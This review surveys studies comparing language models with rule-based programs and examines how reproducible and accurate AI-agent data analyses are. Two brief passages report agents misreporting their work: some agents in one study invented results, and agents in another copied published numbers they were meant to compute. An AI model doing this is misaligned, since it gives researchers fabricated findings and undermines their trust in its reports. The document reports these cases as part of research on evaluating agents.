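Language models lead most consistently at extracting data from ordinary writing. Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, tested several methods of extracting each patient's symptoms, temperature, vaccinations and date of first symptoms from 151 Japanese clinic notes. Physicians studied 622 other notes and wrote regular expressions, which are character patterns that a program searches for.

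The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines precision P (the share of extracted items that are correct) with recall R (the share of items in the notes that the method finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The physicians' rules scored 0.685. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with 18 examples, scored 0.875. Gemma 2 27B, an open model that the researchers trained further on the other notes, scored 0.906, but its lead over Claude could be due to chance. Both models date from 2024, so their advantage over the rules does not depend on recent progress.

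The gains were large for vaccination history and the date of first symptoms, which doctors describe in many ways. A doctor might write "yesterday morning", and the program has to work out the date from the day of the visit. A pattern can handle that phrase if somebody has thought of it, but no set of 622 notes contains every phrase a doctor might use.

*Locally deployed large language model for real-world lecanemab eligibility pre-screening* compared a rule-based program with a language model on sorting 99 people by whether their records made them eligible for lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The program classified 79 people correctly and the model 93, a statistically significant difference. Some of the program's 20 errors came from unusual ways of writing that a patient did not have a condition. In others, it mistook a disease the doctor was only considering for a confirmed diagnosis,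 or confused a patient's test result with the laboratory's reference range printed beside it.

*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* compares lists of key phrases with a language model for extracting facts from documents about medical devices, using human readings as the reference. Which method was right more often depended on the type of information. To decide whether a company had tested its device at several sites, the phrase lists included terms such as "multicenter" and "multiple hospitals", and they agreed with the human readers 72% of the time, against 94% for the model. For descriptions of a device's software features, the figures were 37% and 76%. But for the part of the body that a device is used on, the phrase lists were slightly ahead, at 88% to 83%. That difference could be due to chance, though it makes sense that a list of phrases works best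 when there are few ways to say something.

These comparisons may understate what rules can do, because in each study the researchers wrote the rules as a baseline for the model. A team that maintained the rules for years, as DXplain's team has, would probably have closed some of the gap.

### Planning

The results so far suggest that rules do better when the input follows a written grammar or comes from a closed list, and models do better when the wording varies. Planning tests this idea well because its inputs are completely formal. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, such as the steps for moving samples between instruments in the right order. Its input file defines every object, every permitted action and the conditions for each action. If formal input were enough to favour rules, planners should be right much more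 often than language models.

Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave 93 problems to nine language models and to Fast Downward, a well-known planner. Fast Downward solved all but two. The best language models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, each solved 59 (63.4%).

Newer language models can solve about as many planning tasks as dedicated planners. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks, many of them far larger than those in earlier tests of language models. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. The three planners had half an hour for each task. Scorpion Maidu solved 234, DecStar 227 and LAMA 204. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Scorpion Maidu by 11 tasks overall,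 but the gap varied widely between types of problem.

| Type of problem (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best of the three planners |
|---|---|---|
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 44 | 31 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 45 | 38 |
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 34 | 29 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 25 | 21 |
| Transport (delivering packages by truck) | 30 | 33 |
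| Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze) | 15 | 22 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 45 |
| Rovers (collecting samples on another planet) | 16 | 34 |

The right-hand column adds up to 253, so a user who knew which planner suited each type of problem would have done slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name in the files with random letters. This makes no difference to a planner, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 tasks solved to 231, and GPT-5 from 205 to 152. Gemini still often identified four of the problem types from their structure, and may have relied on memorized solution methods for those. It never identified the other four types but solved only seven fewer tasks across them, so memorization cannot explain most of its success.

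Two other studies show planners failing on large problems. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems, while the planners OPTIC and Fast Downward solved 22 and 13 within five minutes. The researchers deliberately chose problems that would strain the planners, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary ones. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro kept finding the shortest possible plans for Blocksworld problems at sizes where LAMA had already failed. At still larger sizes, it went abruptly from finding the shortest plans to failing completely, without first producing valid plans that were too long.

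### Why formal input is not enough

OPSIN and a planner both work from exact rules. The rules of chemical naming determine the structure, so OPSIN only has to apply them. The rules of a planning problem determine only which actions are allowed at each step, so the planner has to search for a sequence that reaches the goal. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps. A planner uses general methods to avoid checking most of them, but on a large enough problem it still runs out of time or memory.

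A language model can sometimes avoid the search. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up, which always works but takes more moves than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues found that the models did especially well on problems with repetitive patterns of action, such as Childsnack and Spanner, where a procedure like this is enough. A programmer who knew the Blocksworld procedure could write it as a short script, which would probably beat both the planner and the model. General-purpose planners don't contain such procedures because they have to accept any problem in the standard format.

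The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that rules are more accurate than language models when somebody can list the possible inputs in advance and the rules lead to the answer without a long search. Chemical names meet both conditions. Clinical notes fail the first, NMR spectra with unexpected peaks partly fail it, and large planning problems fail the second. DXplain is an intermediate case because its inputs come from a fixed list, but people must first translate the patient's record into terms from that list.

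### When the model can call the program

An agent can run a rule-based program instead of doing the task itself. An agent with access to OPSIN, for example, can give it a chemical name and report the structure it returns. The conversion is then as accurate as OPSIN's own, unless the agent copies the name wrongly, doesn't use the program or makes a mistake in the code that calls it. GPT-5's low scores on chemical names apply only when the model does the conversion itself.

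*NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes structures from NMR spectra and checks them with fixed rules. The design resembles DENDRAL's, except that a language model generates the candidates. One rule requires each candidate to match the known molecular formula exactly. Another calculates the total number of rings and double bonds from the formula. For C8H16O, the formula in the DENDRAL example, the total is (2 × 8 + 2 − 16) / 2 = 1, and a ketone's double bond to oxygen accounts for it. Two more rules compare the number of hydrogen atoms and the number of distinct atomic surroundings with the spectrum.

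On a set of 15 molecules, the agent's first choice was right 71% of the time with Kimi K2.6 and 67% with GPT-5.4. Graduate students had scored 67%. Two general coding agents, which could run Python but lacked the special tools, scored 40% (Codex with GPT-5.5) and 24% (Claude Code with Opus 4.7). The tools probably helped, since GPT-5.4 with them scored higher than the newer GPT-5.5 without them. But the agent also had reference tables of peak positions, so the rules may not be the only reason it did better.

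The advantage did not hold for every model on a harder set of 34 drug-like molecules. The agent scored 21% with Kimi K2.6 but 8% with GPT-5.4, below the 13% that Codex scored without the tools. The four checks can reject a structure that contradicts the data, but many wrong structures pass all of them, and the model still has to propose the right one.

A language model could instead read patients' records for DXplain. Feldman and colleagues report preliminary work in which a model extracted findings from a patient's record and translated them into DXplain's vocabulary. The model would replace the doctors and researchers who prepared the 36 cases by hand, and DXplain would still produce the diagnoses. But any finding the model misread would enter DXplain as a fact, so somebody would need to check the extracted findings against the record.

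## Does the same analysis give the same result twice?

An accuracy score does not show whether a laboratory would get the same answer if it ran the analysis again. A language model given the same data and instructions a second time may write a different analysis. Rerunning a saved script keeps the method the same, but the numerical results can still differ between computers. After a few years, the laboratory may be unable to repeat either, because the script no longer runs or the provider has withdrawn the model.

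### Asking a model to write the analysis again

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave language models the kind of job that a manager might give a junior analyst. The data were 3,718 appointments to public posts in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, in one file for each year from 2013 to 2024. The models had to write Python code that would:

1. combine the 12 files;
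2. sort the records and mark a reappointment wherever the same person, position and organization had appeared before;
3. count the appointments and reappointments for each organization in each year, and calculate the reappointment rate;
4. fit a straight line relating that rate to the number of appointments;
5. draw a chart.

The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Cui and Alexander tested each model both with one prompt asking for a single script covering all five steps and with five prompts asking for a separate script for each step. They used four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 6 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 480 attempts. GPT-5-mini does not accept a temperature setting, so all its runs used the default of 1.

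Single scripts tended to finish more often, because in the five-script version a failure at one step stopped everything after it. All of Gemini 3 Flash's single scripts ran, but none of its five-script sets did, because the second script always had a wrong file path.

Almost every file that the code produced had the right columns and plausible values, and so would have passed a format check. The contents agreed less well when Cui and Alexander compared each file with a human analyst's, and the files from steps 2 and 3 were the least likely to match. They also found that the ten runs of each combination did not always produce the same output, even at a temperature of zero.

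These differences affected the fitted lines. The slopes fell into distinct clusters, some positive and some negative, which suggests that the scripts analyzed the data in a few different ways. Cui and Alexander attribute these different analyses to choices that the instructions left open.

One choice was which records to include, and some scripts left out whole files. A script that skips 2013 counts a person reappointed in 2014 as new. This may help explain why the models' reappointment rates were nearly always lower than the human analyst's when the two differed.

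How a script broke ties when sorting could also change the result. Suppose a person appears twice in the same post in the same year, and the original data mark only one record as a reappointment. If the script puts the unmarked record first, it leaves both records as they are and counts one reappointment. If it puts the marked record first, it may keep that mark and also mark the other record as a repeat, counting two.

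Missing values had a more direct effect on the slope. About 1.5% of the records have no organization listed. The Python library pandas drops these records by default when it groups data by organization, but a script that first fills the blanks with "Unknown" keeps them as an extra group. In an invented example, three organizations make 10, 20 and 30 appointments in a year, of which 2, 5 and 9 are reappointments. The reappointment rates are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and the fitted slope is +0.005. If an "Unknown" group of four appointments is added, two of them reappointments, its rate is 0.50 and the slope becomes −0.005, so four records out of 64 reverse the direction of the relationship. The real data had far more groups, so a few blanks would usually matter less.

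The slope can change sign without changing the conclusion. Analysts usually divide the slope by its standard error to get a t-statistic, and treat a value above about 2 or below about -2 as evidence of a real relationship. Most runs gave values near zero, as the human analysis did, so they agreed that the data showed no clear relationship. None of the five-script runs fell outside that range, but a few of the single-script runs did. A laboratory that ran the analysis once and got one of those scripts would have reported a relationship that most other runs did not find.

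The study covers one task and one dataset, and its instructions were deliberately loose. The human analysis was one reasonable reading of them, so a different result was not necessarily wrong. The models wrote their code without seeing its output. An agent could have corrected Gemini's file path after the first error message, and might have noticed the blank organizations. Two of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

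### Do agents agree with themselves?

Later studies suggest that results still vary when agents can run code and fix errors. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on four scientific tasks and found that in 42% of the combinations of agent set-up and task, some runs finished and others did not. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports similar inconsistency on multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of 48 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 48%, but all three times on only 29%.

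Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, used recent models to measure agreement on the conclusion itself. Liu simulated 700 months of investment returns and eight possible predictors, so the right answer was known in advance. In some datasets one predictor had a weak real effect, and in others none did. Each agent built a forecasting model and decided whether it would beat the historical average. For 40 of the datasets, each agent did the whole task three times.

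| Model | All three runs agree, no real predictor | All three runs agree, weak real predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% |

Each percentage is based on only 20 datasets, so the differences among the three commercial models mean little. Even so, these models did not give the same verdict all three times in 15% to 30% of cases. The conventional test that Liu used for comparison applies a fixed formula, so it would return the same verdict every time.

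The wording of the prompt also affected the results. In a separate experiment, Liu added one sentence about earlier research to otherwise identical prompts. Opus 5.5 predicted success for 32% of datasets when the sentence was sceptical and 61% when it was optimistic. A laboratory that wants to repeat an agent's analysis therefore has to keep the exact prompt.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, show that such disagreements can come from how agents choose to measure the same thing. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for a large US investment fund and six questions about how its market had changed. One question was whether trading volume had risen. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6%. Both can be right, because a rising share price can increase the dollar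 value of trading even when fewer shares are traded.

The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation in the answers on volume. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that chose the same measure, it spanned no more than 0.25 points. So the agents carried out a given method almost identically and differed mainly in which method they chose.

The choice also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one family of statistics, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used another. To measure volume, 34 of the 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A laboratory that switched models could therefore change its method unintentionally.

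Gao and Xiao then tried to get the Claude agents' results to agree. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed it sharply on some questions, but mostly through imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement reached by imitation is poor evidence that the agents have found a better method.

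### The same football data, 29 times

Human analysts also disagree. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same records of 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees to test whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant difference.

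The teams adjusted for different variables, such as a player's position, height or league, and used 21 different combinations of them. Neither the teams' expertise nor other teams' ratings of their work readily explained the spread in their results. The question's ambiguity probably contributed. A team could take it to ask whether darker-skinned players get more red cards, or whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently, and only the second reading requires adjusting for position.

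Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents the same football data and two other datasets, and told them exactly which quantity to estimate. Across 4,946 runs with four models, independent runs still often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. A third of the runs failed a check by an AI auditor, some because the agent had invented its results, but the disagreement persisted among the rest. The researchers had set the temperature to 1 to encourage variety, so a cautious laboratory would probably see less variation.

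Reviewers do not reliably identify an analysis whose conclusion differs from the others. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents assigned different personas often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, yet most human experts on independent panels approved 78% of the agents' reports.

Comparisons with the 29 teams need some care because the teams were different analysts with different training, whereas a laboratory that asks one model twice might reasonably expect one analyst's habits. To some extent, it gets them. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends with the same basic form of regression. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58% of human teams measured relative changes instead, which none of the agents did. The agents' instructions may have steered them towards a trend, but close agreement between runs can still reflect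 a shared habit, whether or not the method is right.

More detailed instructions make results more consistent. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one of the 29 human teams and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure. In *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), a model answered set questions about research papers, such as whether the code was public, using a written definition for each. Over ten runs, it agreed with human readers on that question 96.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, even though the temperature was not zero. Although the model itself answered each question, its results were very consistent because the definitions left it little to decide.

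### Why a temperature of zero is not enough

The tiny arithmetic differences that can change a model's output even at a temperature of zero come from rounding. Computers store most decimal numbers with a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100 + 0.8 to 101.

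Real models keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. The model then generates every later token from a slightly different text, and the two answers can become increasingly different.

When a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most language models, repeats one of the model's main calculations 1,000 times on the same data, the results are identical to the last digit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses this result to show that a common explanation for why the order of additions changes is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, a GPU does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

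The article instead attributes the differences to how servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. With a large batch, each of the GPU's processing units can add up a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some units would otherwise be idle, so the software may split a sum across several units and then add the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, so the same request can get a different answer depending on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

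Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how much this affects answers to test questions. They ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero. A model's accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 15% between runs. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to only half of 100 college mathematics questions, and for none of them did it produce the same text every time. On a simpler task about following directions,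 it gave the same answer every time to 99.6% of the questions, but the same text for only 46%.

Longer answers were less stable, as expected if each token is another chance to diverge. The models are now old, but the cause lies in the servers, so replacing the models has not removed it. When Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its output was identical every time.

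For many tasks, the exact wording of a model's output does not matter. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), the text varied about 1% to 7% of the time at a temperature of zero, but another language model judged the meaning to be the same in more than 99% of cases. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that a controlled process does not need identical output from the model, as long as the variation cannot reach the official record. For instance, a laboratory could let a model describe a damaged sample in different words each time if the record contains only the code "damaged".

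### Deterministic servers

When exact repetition matters, server operators can now provide it. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The model then gave identical answers to all 1,000 repeats of a request about Feynman.

Deterministic servers are slower. In a test with 1,000 requests to a small model, the ordinary server took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary server, though its developers had not yet tried hard to optimize it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a widely used open-source server. Two separate training runs of a model using that mode gave identical results.

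These methods help only users who control the server or whose provider offers such a mode. They also guarantee identical output only on the same hardware and software. Thinking Machines notes that a different GPU or software version may give different values. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of GPUs can alter the answers. Reasoning models were the most sensitive, because a rounding difference early in their reasoning can change the rest of it.

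Deterministic serving also does not solve the larger problem in Cui and Alexander's study, which is that different reasonable scripts give different slopes. A model would write the same script every time it received the same prompt, so the slope would always fall in the same cluster and the laboratory would lose its only sign of the problem. A slightly reworded prompt could still lead the model to write a script that gives a different slope.

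### Running a saved script again

Rerunning a saved script avoids these problems because the model doesn't have to write it again. Most scripts give the same result every time they run on the same computer with the same data. *Computational Reproducibility in Metabolite Quantification* (2023) tested programs that estimate the concentrations of chemicals in living tissue from magnetic resonance measurements. One of them, LCModel, gave exactly the same results on every run. Another, cQUEST, uses random numbers, and its results varied slightly. A programmer can remove this variation by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers.

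Moving a script to another computer is riskier, as chemists found with the "Willoughby–Hoye" scripts. Patrick Willoughby, Thomas Hoye and a colleague at the University of Minnesota published these in 2014 to help predict the NMR spectrum of a candidate structure. A flexible molecule can take several shapes, each with its own peak positions. The scripts used each shape's energy to calculate how common it should be, then averaged the peak positions accordingly.

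The scripts read the energies and the peak positions from separate files and matched them by their place in a list. The Python function that made the list returns file names in whatever order the operating system supplies. The two sets of files lined up on some systems, but on others the scripts could combine one shape's energy with another shape's peaks.

Suppose 90% of the molecules have one shape, with a peak at 170, and 10% have the other, with a peak at 180. The correct average is 0.9 × 170 + 0.1 × 180 = 171. If the script swaps the files, it reports 179. The script doesn't crash, and it may give the same answer every time on any one computer.

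Chemists at the University of Hawaii discovered the fault in 2019 while checking the structure of a compound from a cyanobacterium, when they got different results on different computers. In their tests, the scripts worked correctly on Windows 10 and an older version of macOS, but not on Ubuntu Linux or a newer macOS. Rerunning the script on the original computer would never have exposed the problem. Press reports at the time said that the fault might have affected more than 100 published studies. The fix was to sort the file names before using them.

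### Scripts that no longer run

More often, an old script fails to run at all on a new computer. In 2022, Ana Trisovic and colleagues reported trying to rerun more than 9,000 files of code in the statistical language R that researchers had deposited in Harvard's data archive. On the first attempt, 74% stopped with an error. After automatic repairs to common faults, such as file paths that existed only on the author's computer, 56% still failed.

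Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, results and notes in one document, often fail to reproduce their saved results. In 2019, João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues tried to run about 860,000 notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. Only 24% ran without errors, and 4% reproduced the saved results. Users can run a notebook's blocks of code in any order, so the saved results may come from an order that nobody recorded.

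Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen later did the same for notebooks linked to biomedical papers. They managed to install the required software for 10,388 of them.

| Outcome | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Stopped with an error | 9,185 (88%) |
| Ran, with different results | 324 (3%) |
| Ran, with identical results | 879 (8%) |

These figures are poor, but most of the failures were obvious. The 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results are more worrying, though some of the differences may be trivial. Few authors had prepared their code for others to run years later. To freeze a script properly, a laboratory would also record the exact version of every library, or store the script in a container, which packages it with the libraries and other supporting software it needs.

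People can also repair code that fails an automatic test. Gao and Xiao cite an audit of a management journal that recovered the reported results of most articles once their data and code had been disclosed. They had AI agents attempt the same for ten of the journal's papers, rewriting the analysis where the original code would not run, and the agents recovered the main estimates in all ten. Gao and Xiao had picked papers with usable data and enough code or documentation, so the result doesn't show how well agents would do with the average script, but it does suggest that they could make old scripts much easier to revive.

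Getting the same number again shows only that the calculation is repeatable. For each of the ten papers, Gao and Xiao's agents also ran about 100 to 250 alternative analyses that a separate agent had judged defensible. One paper's frozen script would return a statistically significant result every time. Of the alternative analyses for that paper, 95% agreed with the published direction of the effect, but only 3% were also significant.

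### When the model itself is gone

A container can keep a script usable for many years, because the laboratory holds a copy of everything in it. Few laboratories can hold a copy of a commercial language model, because the provider keeps the model on its own servers and decides when to replace it.

In March 2023, OpenAI gave less than a week's notice that it would withdraw Codex, its early code-writing model, which about 100 research papers had used. After protests, OpenAI kept it available to researchers for a time, but the decision was the company's. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that define how a model works) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but preserving a model does not oblige the company to let laboratories use it.

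A provider can also change a model while keeping its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. A laboratory that ran the programs without editing them would have seen most of them fail, even if the code itself was no worse.

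Users can guard against this by requesting a dated version where the provider offers one. Liu could not do so for the two GPT-6.1 models, which OpenAI supplied only under undated names, so Liu reran part of the original experiment as a control while testing a new instruction on them. The false alarm rates were 20% and 41%, close to the earlier 16% and 44%, so there was no sign of a large change. A laboratory that uses a model could take the same precaution by keeping a set of old cases and rerunning them at regular intervals.

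Models with downloadable weights are easier to preserve. A laboratory can store the weights with the server software and run them without the original provider, although exact repetition may also require the same type of GPU. If the weights can't be downloaded, the simplest protection is to save an unchanged copy of the analysis script. The New Brunswick analysis needs only the 12 data files, Python and a few libraries, so any of the working scripts from the 480 attempts could still run after all six models become unavailable.

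## How often is analysis code written by a model wrong?

Freezing a script also preserves any mistakes in it, so a laboratory needs to know how often a model's code is wrong. The error rate depends largely on how fully the request specifies the analysis. The best current models make almost no errors when the analysis is fully specified. When recent models are given only a scientific claim and a dataset, they usually reach the published conclusion but match the published number less than half the time. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because the published number may depend on undocumented choices.

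### Reanalyzing 180 published studies

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had agents reanalyze 180 studies in psychology, economics and political science, all published between 2009 and 2018. For each study, trained social scientists had written one plain-language claim, for example that one condition increased an outcome relative to another. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 received the claim, the paper and the data, but not the original code. In each run, it had to:

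1. read the paper and inspect the data;
2. choose the variables, the sample and the statistical model;
3. write and run the code;
4. report a test statistic and say whether the data supported the claim, contradicted it or were inconclusive.

The researchers told the agent not to copy any statistic from the paper. A run ended after 100 messages or $5 of computing. The agent analyzed each study five times, each time from scratch, and the researchers averaged the five effect sizes and took the majority verdict.

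The studies used many different tests, so the researchers converted the results to a common measure, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If two groups average 105 and 100 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.5. A result counted as a strict match if it was within 0.05 of the published value (0.45 to 0.55 in this example) and as a loose match if it was within 0.20.

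For 11 studies, none of Opus 4.7's five runs produced a usable effect size. The table shows its results for the other 169, along with the results of two other models on the same task.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 of the original | 24% | 34% | 31% |
| Effect size within 0.20 of the original | 50% | 58% | 55% |
| Same conclusion as the original | 80% | 81% | 83% |

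If the 11 studies count as failures, Opus 4.7's strict score falls to 22%.

Correct code can still fail to match the original result, so a strict score of 24% does not mean that 76% of the code was wrong. For some studies, the original data were unavailable, so the agents used data from a later attempt to repeat the study. Even perfect code would probably give a different number on a new sample, and the agents matched the original less often on these studies. A one-sentence claim can also be tested in several reasonable ways. Some of the mismatches must be coding errors, but the researchers could not say how many.

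Removing the methods section from the papers left the strict score at 24%, and giving the agents only the abstract lowered it to 22%. The agents apparently based their analyses on the claim and the structure of the data, and made little use of the original researchers' description of their methods. By contrast, when Bertran and colleagues gave agents one football team's method, the agents stayed close to that team's estimate. A laboratory that wants a particular method should therefore probably state it in the request, since attaching a paper that describes it may have little effect.

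Human researchers had already reanalyzed 84 of the 180 studies in a separate project, and 82 of these allowed a comparison with Opus 4.7. The agent met the strict standard for matching the original effect size in 40% of them, against 28% for the human analysts. On the loose standard, the rates were nearly equal, at 65% and 66%. The agent agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of the studies and the human analysts in 83%.

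This is not good evidence that the agent was more accurate, because the human analysts were free to pursue any analysis they could defend, while the agent was told to test the claim using the paper. Its effect sizes correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46) and hardly at all with the human analysts' (0.11). An analyst who follows a paper closely will tend to agree with it, even when it is wrong. Some of the studies may also have been in the models' training data, although testing whether the models could recall the published effect sizes did not change the results much.

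### Working from a description of the method

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents a task closer to routine work, carrying out a method that was already fixed. They used 48 papers in economics and political science whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and removed the numbers from its results tables. An agent then had to write a Python script for each table to recompute the missing numbers from the data. The agent had no access to the paper, the original code or the results. In earlier trials, agents with access to the results had often copied them.

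The researchers tested seven combinations of a model and an agent program, the software that lets the model run code and read files. Regression coefficients, such as the slope of a fitted line, made up about a third of the numbers in the tables, more than any other kind of result. The agents' coefficients had the same sign as the originals 78% to 91% of the time, while guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, came within 2% of the original value for 43% of coefficients, and more than 80% of its coefficients fell inside the original 95% confidence interval. These figures exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce, almost a fifth of the total.

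GPT-5.4 also had the lowest sign agreement, 78%, when it ran in a simpler program and used less than half as many tokens. An error rate therefore applies to the combination of model, software and token budget.

For tables that scored poorly, another agent compared the new code with the original and traced each discrepancy to a cause. The most common cause was that the paper had left out or misdescribed something the original code did. In one paper, a column recorded political party as a number, and the description did not say which number meant Democrats. Claude Opus 4.6 assumed 100 and GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200, and both scripts ran. The agents' own errors were the second most common cause, and accounted for a fairly small share for the strongest agents. These shares are approximate because an AI system assigned the causes.

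### Simulations in materials science

Agents did worse on AUTOMAT, a benchmark of 85 claims from ten papers in computational materials science. Many of the claims depend on long simulations with specialist software. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score each attempt from 1 to 5 against expert-written steps that the agents could not see, and counted a score of at least 4 as a success. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 53% of the claims and GPT-5.4 on 23%. The judge was slightly stricter than human experts. In a sample of 40 attempts, it passed 13 and they passed 15.

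The five agents in the study succeeded on 37% to 71% of claims when they had the original researchers' code, trained models or data. When they had to rebuild the procedure from the paper, all except Opus 4.6 scored close to zero. In other tasks, the agents received the finished output of a simulation and only had to judge whether it supported the claim. They succeeded on 36% to 45% of these tasks, so running the simulations was not the only difficulty.

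### The newest models

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced all of their models that these three studies tested. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in November 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 56 brain imaging tasks. The models did each task twice, once with a protocol that specified the tools, steps and settings, and once with only the goal, the data and the required outputs. In 12 of the tasks, the data had faults, such as corrupted images, that the models had to notice.

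Opus 5.5 scored 0.994 out of 1 with the protocol, fully solving 55 of the 56 tasks, and 0.949 without it. All 11 commercial models scored at least 0.935 with the protocol, and their scores fell by an average of 0.09 without it.

The eight models with downloadable weights scored 0.38 lower on average without the protocol. The best of them scored 0.845 with it, and none scored above 0.658 without it. A laboratory can store these models and keep running them for years, but if it chooses them for that reason, it will have to write fuller instructions.

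### Where the errors arise

Code that stops with an error message used to be a large part of the problem. In mid-2025, Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues asked models to write programs with two little-known Python libraries (*GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries*). GPT-4.1 succeeded in every run, but most of the other models succeeded in fewer than half. The models had one attempt and could not see error messages. Agents can see error messages and fix the code. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) reports that as models improve, the main difficulty moves from writing code that runs to writing code that is scientifically correct.

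By September 2026, one large audit had found that a model's analysis code failed much more often by running and giving a wrong answer than by giving no answer. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent called DS-STAR, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks. The agent scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of those cases (38% of all the tasks), it delivered a normal-looking answer that was wrong, and in only 84 it delivered nothing. The tasks were hard and the model was one of DeepSeek's lighter ones, so a stronger model would probably make fewer errors of both kinds.

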